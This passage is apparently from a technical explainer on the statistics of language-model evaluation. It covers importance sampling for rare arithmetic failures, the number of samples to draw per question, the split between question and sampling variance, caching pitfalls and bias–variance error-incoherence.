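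Voting would correct at least one of the paper's examples of repeated failure. In that example, Qwen has to express 319/1,276, which is exactly a quarter, as a percentage. Five of eight solutions get it wrong, but they give four different answers between 24.7 and 24.75, none more than twice. The correct answer appears three times, so it wins the vote. By the definitions used earlier, these are random errors, even though they all come from the same faulty division.

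### How much concentration chance would produce

A small number of failures can't spread evenly over a large number of values, so the distance can be high even when failures aren't concentrated. At K = 16, Qwen fails about 20 of the 90,720 versions of the fog problem, and the parameter for minutes has 70 possible values. Even if all 20 failures had different values, 50 of the 70 values would have none, and the distance would be 50/70, or 0.71. If the failures fell on values at random, some would share a value, and the average distance would be about 0.75. The reported 0.914 is higher than that, but much of it comes from the small number of failures.

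Measures of unevenness are known to have this problem. *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units* (Carrington and Troske, 1997) demonstrates that standard segregation indexes show substantial unevenness in small workplaces or occupations even when people end up in them at random. It proposes measuring the distance from a random allocation instead of an even one. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2017) proves that the measured distance is still a good basis for a test, even with fewer observations than categories, provided the threshold accounts for how large that distance would be if the true distribution were even.

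An evaluator can get that comparison by shuffling: assign the same number of failures to versions at random, compute the distances, and repeat this many times. Kim and colleagues compare their distances only with zero. For the fog template, a calculation of the random baseline gives:

| Parameter | Reported distance | Average if 20 failures fall at random |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes (70 values) | 0.914 | 0.75 |
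| Most uneven parameter with 12 values | 0.833 | 0.30 |

The parameter with 12 values is much better evidence of concentration than the one with 70, although its distance is lower.

Shuffling individual versions is still too generous a test, because the 20 versions are not separate arithmetic problems. The fog template has three cities and three kinds of weather, so each set of numbers appears in nine versions. A model that gets a multiplication wrong in one version will probably get it wrong in several of the others. A distance of 0.914 means that all the failures fall on six of the 70 values for minutes, and they could come from as few as six sets of numbers. Any six sets with different minutes would give the same distance. The distance therefore shows that changing the city doesn't help the model, but it doesn't show that particular numbers of minutes are difficult. The evidence is stronger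 for the 12-value parameter. Six random sets of numbers would cover about five of its values on average, while the reported distance corresponds to two.

The rise in distance with K needs the same correction, since larger votes leave fewer failures. On the fog template, failing versions fell from about 160 at K = 4 to about 20 at K = 16. For a parameter with 70 values, random scatter would raise the distance from 0.26 to 0.75 over that range, more than the observed rise from 0.629 to 0.914.

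The dice template doesn't have this problem, because Qwen failed more than 10,000 of its versions at K = 4 and still failed over 6,000 at K = 16, which kept the random baseline at or below about 0.05. The largest distance still rose from 0.424 to 0.538. On the harvest template, Qwen's failures fell only from about 360 to 250. The two largest distances there rose from 0.835 to 0.878 and from 0.623 to 0.752, while the baseline rose by at most 0.03. Voting does concentrate the failures on both templates, though less than the figures close to 0.9 on other templates suggest.

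The names, drinks and locations in the problem should make no difference, and the researchers' histograms show failures spread roughly evenly over them. If a general fault in the method caused the unevenness in other parameters, these would probably be uneven too.

### What a stored pool can distort

A second problem is that the simulated votes all draw on stored answers. If a model usually gets a version right but many of its 16 stored answers happen to be wrong, every vote will draw on those same 16, and the chance errors will look like a failure that persists across votes.

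The effect can be large. For a version with p = 0.95 whose wrong answers all agree, a vote of 16 fresh samples fails about three or four times in 10 million. But about 4% of pools of 16 contain three or more wrong answers by chance, and votes drawn from those pools fail far more often. Averaged over all pools, a vote of 16 answers drawn from a pool of 16 fails about 5 times in 10,000, which is more than a thousand times the true rate and similar to several of the rates reported for Qwen.

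How much this affected the results depends on how many versions had a p in this range, which the paper doesn't report. But the rates at large K are probably too high as a result, and their confidence intervals are too narrow. To check the intervals, the researchers compared them with the average of a billion votes from the same stored answers. This tests how precisely the method measures the pools' failure rate, which can differ from the model's.

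Models are also harder to compare. On the fish template with K = 16, the failure rate was 0.0614% for Qwen and 0.0254% for gpt-oss. Kim and colleagues use this 2.4-fold difference to argue that models with almost the same accuracy can differ in reliability. But Qwen had a pool of 16 answers and gpt-oss had 40, and a smaller pool inflates the rate more. The models also ran at different temperatures, as their developers recommended. Pool size and temperature may account for some of the gap.

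However, unlucky pools can't explain why the failures share particular numbers. Each version has its own pool, so bad luck would affect versions with all sorts of numbers. Gemini's failures at K = 16 were nearly all on the 150 versions that contain both 35 and 43, each with its own 32 answers. The finding that this multiplication causes repeated failures is therefore well supported, and so is the finding for 2/7, which appears in thousands of versions of the juggling problem. The claim about one part water has less evidence behind it. If it refers to K = 16, it comes from about 20 failing versions and perhaps only three sets of numbers. Drawing fresh answers for just the failing versions would take little compute and would separate unlucky pools from systematic failures, but the paper reports no such test.

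### Why rare failures are expensive to measure

Besides identifying difficult numbers, the researchers wanted to measure very low failure rates, such as 1 in 100,000, without testing millions of inputs. Engineers call this level of reliability (99.999%) "five nines".

The usual way to estimate a failure rate is to test randomly chosen inputs and count the failures. If the failure rate is r and n inputs are tested, the standard error of the estimate, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is √(r(1 − r)/n). Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million tests, of which only about 100 fail. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the rate takes a hundred times as many tests, or about a billion.

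When failures are concentrated in certain inputs, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate with fewer samples by testing those inputs more often and correcting for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling. Each input has a probability P under ordinary random selection and a probability Q under the new selection, and the evaluator counts each failure as P/Q failures. A failure on an input selected a hundred times as often as usual therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure, which makes the estimate correct on average.

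In Gemini's harvest problems, 1 version in 540 contains both 35 and 43. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 draws and takes half of them from those versions. Each failure there gets a weight of (1/540)/(1/2), or 1/270. About 257 of the 500 votes on these versions fail, for a total weight of 0.95. Dividing by the 1,000 draws gives a failure rate of 0.095%, the same as before. Ordinary random selection would find about one failure in 1,000 draws, too few for a useful estimate.

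If every input either always failed or always passed, the ideal Q would select only failing inputs, in their original proportions. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) explains that a single draw would then give the exact failure rate. But setting up this Q requires already knowing that rate and which inputs fail.

### Learning where to look

The cross-entropy method finds an approximation to the ideal Q by trial and error. In Kim and colleagues' version, each parameter has its own distribution, and the software draws the values of the different parameters independently. The procedure has six steps:

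1. Start with equal probabilities for all values of every parameter.
2. Draw N versions of the problem from the current distribution and hold a vote on each. The researchers tried values of N from 500 to 100,000.
3. Keep only the versions that failed, each with its weight P/Q.
4. For every parameter value, calculate its share of the total weight of the failures.
5. Move the current probabilities one tenth of the way toward these shares.
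6. Repeat from step 2, for ten rounds in all.

The name refers to step 4. Cross-entropy (here, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) shows that, for variables with a fixed list of values, the adjustable distribution closest to the ideal one is the one that matches the shares among the failures.

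Moving the probabilities only a tenth of the way in each round keeps a few early failures from dominating. If all the failures have the same value, that value's probability covers 65% of the distance to 1 in ten rounds, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. In the harvest example, 35 then has a probability of 69% and 43 has a probability of 66%, so both appear in about 45% of draws.

Finally, the software mixes the learned distribution with the original one, so that 10%, 30% or 50% of draws still come from the original. Otherwise, a failure at a value the procedure had almost stopped drawing would get a very large weight and could ruin the estimate. With 10% ordinary draws, no weight can exceed 10. In the harvest example, the combination of 35 and 43 then comes up in about 41% of draws, some 220 times as often as under random selection.

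The method works well in engineering problems with the right structure. De Boer and colleagues give the example of a small network with random travel times, where the shortest route exceeds a given length with a probability of about 1.3 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation took 100 million runs to reach a relative error of 3%. Importance sampling reached the same precision with 100,000 runs, after five rounds of 1,000 runs to find a good distribution.

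### How much it saved

Kim and colleagues express the saving as the number of inputs that random selection needs, divided by the number their method needs for an equally narrow confidence interval. These are the results with 10% ordinary draws:

| Model and template | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, length of fish | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Qwen, harvest | 5.36 | 15.84 | 17.12 |
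| Qwen, popcorn | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| Gemini, harvest | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The savings grow with K where the failures become more concentrated. The popcorn problems, where the failures don't become more concentrated, show hardly any savings. This is evidence that the concentration is real, since a distribution that favors the wrong values would make the estimate worse.

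The figure of 156 highlighted in the paper's abstract is an outlier. At the largest K for each model, the median saving over the 17 combinations is 4.6, and only five reach ten, none of them involving gpt-oss. The outlier also depends on the settings, falling to 85 with 30% ordinary draws and 83 with 50%. Gemini's harvest failures suit the method unusually well because they involve a single pair of numbers. If a model failed on two different pairs, drawing the parameters independently would waste many tests on mixed pairs that the model answers correctly.

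An evaluator working on a new model should expect somewhat smaller savings than those reported. The researchers had already generated answers to all the versions, so they could use the best value of N for each level of precision. They also counted each vote as one test, whatever the value of K. This doesn't affect the ratio between the two methods at a given K, but a vote of 16 requires four times as many samples as a vote of 4.

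### Failures too rare to find

The researchers detected no failures in nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, four for gpt-oss and five for Gemini. Qwen's failures on one other template disappeared at K = 8. For these cases, the paper gives only an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate. That limit assumes a million independent votes, but the votes came from stored answers to about 100,000 versions. With 100,000 independent votes, the limit would be ten times as high.

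The concentration results therefore provide no information about the combinations in which a model performed best. They also don't reach the five-nines reliability in the paper's title, which corresponds to a failure rate of 0.001%. The lowest failure rate that the researchers estimated was 17 times higher, at 0.017%, for gpt-oss on the fish template.

Lower failure rates would be harder to estimate because step 3 can't use a round without failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a first round of 1,000 draws has only a 1% chance of containing a failure. A standard solution, described by Kroese and colleagues, is to start with a less extreme event and tighten its definition each round. This requires a score for how close each input came to failing. The share of wrong answers in each vote could serve as that score, but Kim and colleagues' procedure uses only whether the vote failed.

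The same problem occurs in other work on language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over input texts often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* changes the model instead of the inputs. It uses deliberately unsafe versions of the model to make harmful outputs more common, then corrects for the change, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids learning a separate distribution, but its accuracy depends heavily on the quantity used to guide the search. For an event with a probability of about 9 in 100,000, its estimate was off by 13% with one quantity and by 69% with another.

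Kim and colleagues' method also needs a list of parameters to adjust, which templates have but ordinary users' questions don't. All three of their models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may no longer make mistakes like 35 × 43 = 1,495. The experiment shows that some small models have specific, repeatable weaknesses in school arithmetic. Whether this kind of search would save effort on stronger models depends on whether their rarer failures are equally concentrated, which is still unknown.

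## Deciding how many samples to draw per question

Kim and colleagues stored between 16 and 40 answers to every version of a problem. Whether another evaluator needs that many depends on the purpose. For a more precise overall score, new questions often help more than repeated samples. Two or three samples per question are enough to estimate roughly how much of the score's uncertainty comes from sampling. Reaching a verdict on a single question can take 30 samples or more.

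### A verdict on one question

Suppose a model gets a question wrong in all K samples. If its success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^K. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

This is an exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on p, so an evaluator who follows the rule will set the limit below the true p at most 5% of the time.

| Samples, all wrong | p may still be as high as |
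|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.095 |
| 64 | 0.046 |

A single wrong answer gives almost no information about p. After four wrong answers in a row, the model might still be right more often than wrong. Some experiments that split a reasoning model's error into bias and variance draw 30 samples. If all 30 are wrong, the success rate could still be nearly 10%. For larger K, the upper limit on p is close to 3/K, so halving it takes about twice as many samples. Showing that p is below 1% takes 299 wrong answers in a row.

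One correct answer in 16 raises the upper limit on p to 0.26. If all 16 answers are correct, the calculation gives a lower limit of 0.83 at the same confidence.

A low p doesn't by itself make a failure systematic, because the wrong answers may be scattered. Agreement among the wrong samples is stronger evidence. If the correct answer were the most common, the probability that five samples would all give the same wrong answer would be at most 1 in 32. Five identical wrong answers therefore rule out a random error at the 95% level.

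These limits apply to a question that the evaluator picked in advance. Among 100 questions with p = 0.5, about six will produce four wrong answers in a row by chance, and an evaluator who looks only at those six will think the model can't do them. To be 95% confident in all 100 limits at once, the evaluator can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.0005, which raises the limit after 16 wrong samples from 0.17 to 0.38. The evaluator can usually get by with fewer samples by drawing a few for every question and then many more for the questions where those were all wrong. The evaluator should then calculate the limits from the later samples alone, because these questions were selected for failing the first few.

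### Where the uncertainty in a score comes from

For an overall score, the evaluator averages over N questions with K samples each. Suppose the questions are a random selection from a larger pool. A sample scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so on a question with success rate p its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of K independent samples has variance p(1 − p)/K. The questions also differ in p, which adds the variance of p across the pool. Averaging over N independent questions divides the total by N:

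variance of the score = (question variance + sampling variance / K) / N

Here the *question variance* is the variance of p from question to question, and the *sampling variance* is the average of p(1 − p). More questions reduce both parts, while more samples per question reduce only the sampling part.

Zhang and colleagues derive this formula, and so does Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's article on model evaluations. Miller advises raising K until the sampling variance divided by K is much smaller than the question variance, since further samples then make little difference. In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is then 1/12 and the sampling variance 1/6, which gives these results:

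| Samples per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance compared with one sample | 100% | 67% | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| Width of the confidence interval | 100% | 82% | 71% | 67% | 58% |

Repeated sampling helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drawing 50 answers per question instead of one reduced the standard error of the Ministral model's score on the MuSR reasoning problems from 1.82 points to 0.91. For Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, where p is near 0 or 1 for most questions, the standard error fell only from 0.56 to 0.45.

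The question variance matters only if the score is meant to apply to questions outside the test. If the evaluator cares only about these N questions, the score's variance is the sampling variance divided by N × K, and enough samples can make it arbitrarily small. In the example of a thousand questions, 950 with p = 0.95 and 50 with p = 0.2, the typical error for that fixed set was 0.7 points with one sample per question and 0.2 with fifteen. If the thousand questions are a selection from a larger pool, the typical error is 0.9 points with one sample per question and 0.55 with fifteen, and drawing more samples per question cannot bring it below 0.52.

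The *intraclass correlation* expresses the balance between the two parts as one number:

intraclass correlation = question variance / (question variance + sampling variance)

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two samples for the same randomly chosen question. It is 1 if the model always repeats its result on a question and 0 if the model is equally likely to answer every question correctly. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 in their pooled samples. Compared with one sample per question, unlimited sampling multiplies the width of a confidence interval by the square root of this correlation, so at 0.40 more sampling could make the interval up to 37% narrower.

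### Five runs of 99 coding problems

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts on a coding benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site that automatically checks submitted programs. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. Nearly all the models ran at a temperature of 0.3.

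Averaged over the models, about 80% of the problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. Some of these problems may still have a p well away from 0 or 1, since a problem with p = 0.9 passes all five runs 59% of the time. The estimated sampling variance was small even after allowing for this. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, so compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around the median model's score by only 14%. By the variance formula, the five runs had already narrowed it by about 11%. The largest possible narrowing was 23%, for Gemini 3 Flash.

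With only 99 problems, the remaining uncertainty was large. Zhou and colleagues ranked the models and tested each of the 15 pairs of neighbors by resampling the problems and the runs. They could not separate 12 of the pairs at the 95% level, including those among the top three models. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% and GPT-4.1-mini 59.0%, and the larger model scored higher in only 57% of the resampled benchmarks. The three pairs they could separate differed by about seven or eight points, and the other 12 by at most 5.5.

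### Paying for questions or for samples

If new questions cost nothing, drawing one sample per question is the best use of a fixed number of samples. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 samples and a question variance five times the sampling variance. Drawing 4 samples for each of 100 questions gives a standard error 68% lower than drawing 40 for each of 10.

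Existing benchmarks often have unused questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its budget plan therefore used all the available questions before varying the wording of the prompt. It treated repeating each request three times as the naive approach.

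New questions for a coding benchmark are expensive, because someone has to write them and check that the tests accept only correct programs. Zhou and colleagues include this cost. If each question costs a fixed amount and each sample a smaller one, multiplying the variance of the score by the total cost leaves two terms that depend on K. One is the question variance times the cost of a sample times K, and the other is the sampling variance times the cost of a question divided by K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

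best K = √[(sampling variance × cost of a question) / (question variance × cost of a sample)]

On the LeetCode problems, the sampling variance was about 0.28 times the question variance. The formula gives one sample per question if a question costs 3.5 times as much as a sample, and five if it costs 88 times as much. Because the number of samples must be whole, two are better than one only if a question costs more than about seven times as much as a sample.

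Misjudging the costs widens the interval only a little. If questions are ten times as expensive as the evaluator thought, the best K is 16 instead of 5, and drawing five samples makes the interval 1.3% wider than the best K would. If questions are a tenth as expensive as the evaluator thought, drawing five samples makes it 9% wider. Zhou and colleagues conclude that on a benchmark like theirs, the main reason to repeat a question is to measure the sampling variance.

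### Why one sample per question can't show the split

A model could average 50% on two benchmarks in different ways. On the first, its probability p of answering correctly is 0.5 for every question. On the second, p is 1 for half the questions and 0 for the other half. The total variance is 0.25 on both, but it is all sampling variance on the first and all question variance on the second. A single run gets about half the answers right on either benchmark, so no analysis of that run can distinguish the two, however many questions they contain.

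A second run distinguishes the two benchmarks because its results match the first run's on every question of the second benchmark but on only about half the questions of the first. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that one of two samples is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). We can therefore estimate the sampling variance as half the share of questions on which two runs differ. In the thousand-question example, two runs would differ on about 106 questions, which gives a sampling variance of 0.053. The total variance for a score of 91.25% is 0.080, so the question variance is 0.027.

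*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the same difficulty for a table with many models and questions. If a strong model misses a question that weaker ones get right, it may have a specific weakness or may just have been unlucky, and one answer from each model isn't enough to tell which.

Two or three runs give only a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation. Zhou and colleagues tested this by estimating it from some of the runs on half their problems and comparing the result with the value for the other half. The average error was about 0.10 with two runs and 0.08 with all five, so most of the error came from having so few problems.

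Mustahsan and colleagues recommend many more trials, 8 to 16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They ran models 64 times on questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools, and tracked how the estimated correlation changed with the number of trials. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.38 with four, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Most of this decline comes from how they calculated the correlation. Averages over K samples differ between questions partly by chance, so their variance is the true variance between questions plus 1/K of the sampling variance. Zhou and colleagues subtract the sampling term, but the published formula of Mustahsan and colleagues doesn't. Subtracting it from their results gives about 0.27 with four trials, 0.28 with eight and 0.30 with 64, so a handful of trials would have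 been enough.

An evaluator can also repeat only some of the questions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the average result of 4,400 planned runs, five on each of 880 coding tasks, without doing them all. If the five runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they do. Cheng and colleagues prove that any interval with guaranteed coverage must therefore stay fairly wide. Their solution is to run every task once and a random quarter of them, 220, a second time. The evaluator has to choose these 220 before seeing any results. If the two runs of these tasks rarely disagree, the unobserved runs probably don't differ much either, and the interval can be narrower. With the same total of 1,100 runs, the interval was narrower than under purely random selection for 15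 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

The sampling variance includes variation from questions that this filter classes as systematic failures, so it does not measure random error alone. In the thousand-question example, 15% of the variance comes from the 50 questions with p = 0.2, which the model fails systematically but still answers correctly now and then. To sort individual questions into random errors and systematic failures, an evaluator needs a vote on each question. Five samples were enough for most questions in that example, but questions with nearly tied votes can take hundreds.

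### Comparing two models on the same questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues. Wang compared many models in pairs on the MATH-500 competition problems, using about 1,000 answers per question from each model. The standard error from sampling was about twice the standard error from the choice of questions. The variance was therefore about four times as large, so unlimited sampling would narrow the interval by about 55%.

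Most of the contradiction disappears because Wang measured the difference between two models' scores. When both models answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The luck of each model's samples doesn't cancel, because the two models draw their answers independently. The variance of the difference is

(variance of pA − pB + (sampling variance of A + sampling variance of B) / K) / N

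where pA and pB are the two models' success rates on the same question. Suppose each model has a question variance of 0.20 and a sampling variance of 0.05, similar to several models in the LeetCode data. The result for one sample per question then depends on how strongly the two models' success rates are correlated:

| Correlation between pA and pB | Part from questions | Part from sampling |
|---|---|---|
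| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For the same two models, question variance can therefore be four times sampling variance in each model's score, while sampling variance is five times question variance in the difference between their scores. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular benchmarks. If those scores come from few samples per question, the correlation between the underlying success rates is higher, because random sampling error lowers the observed correlation.

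The effect is strongest for closely related models. Wang describes two training runs that started from the same version of a model, where the standard error from the choice of software tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error from sampling. An evaluator who wants to know whether a small change in training helped should therefore draw many samples per question.

Temperature also affects how much of the noise comes from sampling. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, Wang found that sampling was the larger source of noise at temperature 0.8 and the questions were the larger source at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, near the lower of these two settings. Their problems were also mostly either easy or impossible for a given model, which leaves little sampling variance at any temperature. They note that a benchmark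 with more problems of medium difficulty would benefit more from repeated sampling.

Miller argues that lowering the temperature to get rid of sampling variance is a mistake. Suppose the probability p of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every p above 0.5 becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. The sampling variance disappears, but the question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is no smaller than before. Averaging more samples would have reduced it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

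Pairing and repeated sampling work best together. Wang estimates how far apart two typical models with scores near 50% must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before the difference is significant at the 5% level:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one sample per question | 12 points |
| Separate scores, many samples | 8 points |
| Same-question differences, one sample | 8 points |
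| Same-question differences, many samples | 2 to 4 points |

Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. With 198 questions, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, going from one sample per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that a test will usually detect from 12.9 to 6.8 points. ("Usually" means four times out of five. Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 because of a slip in calculating the effect of the correlation.)

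Zhou and colleagues also gave every model the same problems in their leaderboard test, which let them detect smaller differences between models. A gap of 7.1 points was enough to separate DeepSeek-V3.2 from Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas comparing only the intervals around each score would have required a gap of about 13 points. The 14% limit on what repetition can achieve applies to those single-model intervals, so more runs might still separate some of the 12 pairs.

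### Treating every run as independent

Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 results, but these are not independent, because five runs on one problem mostly repeat the same result. The standard formula for the variance of a proportion, score × (1 − score) / 495, assumes independence, so it doesn't apply here. By that formula, the uncertainty would shrink toward zero with enough runs even if the benchmark had only two questions.

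For GPT-4.1, the pooled formula gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points if the score is meant to apply to new problems and 4.1 points if it applies only to these 99. Across the models, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. For new problems, pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (K − 1) × intraclass correlation, which is about 4 for five runs and a correlation of 0.74. For the fixed set, pooling overstates the variance because it treats differences between problems as random sampling error.

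Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula, but the intervals they report are much wider than it would give. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, with an interval from 28% to 60%. Pooling the 64 trials per question would have given a margin of 2.4 points on either side.

The remedy is to average the samples for each question and then calculate the standard error from the N averages. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, does this when the user sets its "epochs" parameter to the number of samples per question. Related questions also need to be grouped. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

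### Keeping samples independent

All these formulas assume independent samples, so each one must come from a fresh request. Software can break this assumption without the evaluator noticing.

A common cause of duplicate samples is a cache on the evaluator's own computer, which saves money by storing responses. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical cache, such as the one in the LangChain programming framework, keeps one response per prompt and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated. An evaluator who asks for 50 samples then gets one answer and 49 copies, so a question with p = 0.5 looks perfectly consistent. Dai and colleagues instead store a list of separate responses for each prompt. In their test on a tool that repairs unclear programming tasks, going from 20 to 40 generated programs cost $0.84 when the first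 20 came from storage and $1.68 when they did not. Replaying stored responses is a good way to check an analysis, but it adds no new evidence about p.

Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, can have a similar effect. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that results soon stopped changing under one repeated seed but shifted noticeably under a different one.

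The success rate can also change while the evaluator is sampling. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to the same version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score was 0.63 out of 1. About 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages followed daily and weekly rhythms, which together moved the score by up to 0.14. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that the provider's servers work differently under heavy load, but they didn't test this, and they used only one problem and one model. Bay and Yearick found hardly any difference between their five sessions with a small Llama model. Still, fifty samples from one afternoon may estimate that afternoon's success rate more precisely than the long-run average.

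Zhou and colleagues sent each model's requests as one batch, so they don't know the order in which the provider processed them. They compared pass rates across the first, second and later runs of each problem and found differences of at most 1.4 points. This comparison can't detect a provider returning the same stored answer five times, or a slow drift over the hours that a batch takes. To detect such effects, they suggest recording the time of every request or shuffling the requests before sending them.

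## Measuring how much of a reasoning model's error is random

An evaluator who samples many answers per question can also calculate how much of a model's total error is random, usually with the bias–variance decomposition. Statisticians mostly apply this method to models trained on different data, but it also works for one fixed model that answers the same question many times. In that case, the *bias* is the error of the model's average answer, and the *variance* measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

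### Splitting the error on one question

Suppose the date question about the year 2100 is multiple-choice, with the options three, four, five and six. The correct answer is four, which the model picks in 20% of samples. It picks five in 70% and six in 10%. We can write each sample as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the option the model picked and 0 for the others. The correct answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of a sample is the sum of its squared differences from the correct answer's list, which is 0 for a correct sample and 2 for a wrong one. Since 80% of samples are wrong, the average squared error is 1.6.

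The model's average answer is (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.8² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 1.14, which is the squared bias. The samples' average squared distance from the average answer is 0.46, which is the variance. The two parts always add up to the total:

error = bias² + variance

1.60 = 1.14 + 0.46

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the random share of the error *error-incoherence*:

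error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of 0. For the date question, error-incoherence is 0.46/1.60, or 29%. For the pen question, with p = 0.95 and only one distinct wrong answer, the error is 0.10 and the variance is 0.095, so error-incoherence is 95%.

When a question has only one wrong answer, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. For a whole benchmark, the researchers divide the sum of the questions' variances by the sum of their errors. In the example with 950 questions at p = 0.95 and 50 at p = 0.2, the error-incoherence is 61%. This means that if someone picks one of the model's wrong answers at random and asks that question again, the model has a 61% chance of answering correctly.

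Random errors make up only 54% of the failures in that example. Error-incoherence is higher mainly because occasional right answers to the 50 hard questions also add to the variance. Bias is different from question variance, which measures how much p differs between questions rather than how far the answers are from being right.

### What changes with logarithms

The main results of Hägele and colleagues' study use a different measure of error. A model gives a probability for each option, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so confident mistakes count heavily. The average answer is the geometric mean of the samples' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the squared distance in both the bias and the variance.

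If a sample is just a letter, its probabilities are 0 and 1, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The researchers therefore add a tiny number, 10⁻¹², to every probability, which gives each wrong sample an error of about 27.6. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out approximate formulas for this case. If m is the share of samples that give the most common answer, then:

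- error ≈ 27.6 × (1 − p)
- bias term ≈ 27.6 × (m − p)
- variance ≈ 27.6 × (1 − m)

When the correct answer is the most common one, m equals p and the bias term is zero. When a wrong answer is the most common, the truth margin is negative and m − p is its size. In the logarithmic version, the bias is therefore nonzero only for systematic failures, whereas with squared error there is a little bias even for the pen question.

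The drawback is that error-incoherence is then close to 1 on every question where the correct answer leads, however rarely the model gets it wrong. Graham and colleagues demonstrate this by running the original study's code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The last column adds the corresponding values for squared error:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Error-incoherence, squared |
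|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible value, and a model that guesses blindly gets a slightly lower one. Squared error gives less extreme values, but the most accurate model still gets the highest.

These formulas apply to the open models in the study, which answered by picking a letter. The researchers asked the commercial models to give each option a probability, and they report similar results when those models picked a letter instead.

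A third version scores each sample as right or wrong. Its bias is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so it equals the error of a vote over many samples. Hägele and colleagues don't calculate error-incoherence from this version. When the most common answer is wrong, a sample that differs from it may be right, so variance reduces the error on that question instead of adding to it. As a result, bias and variance averaged across questions no longer sum to the average error.

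### Thirty samples per question

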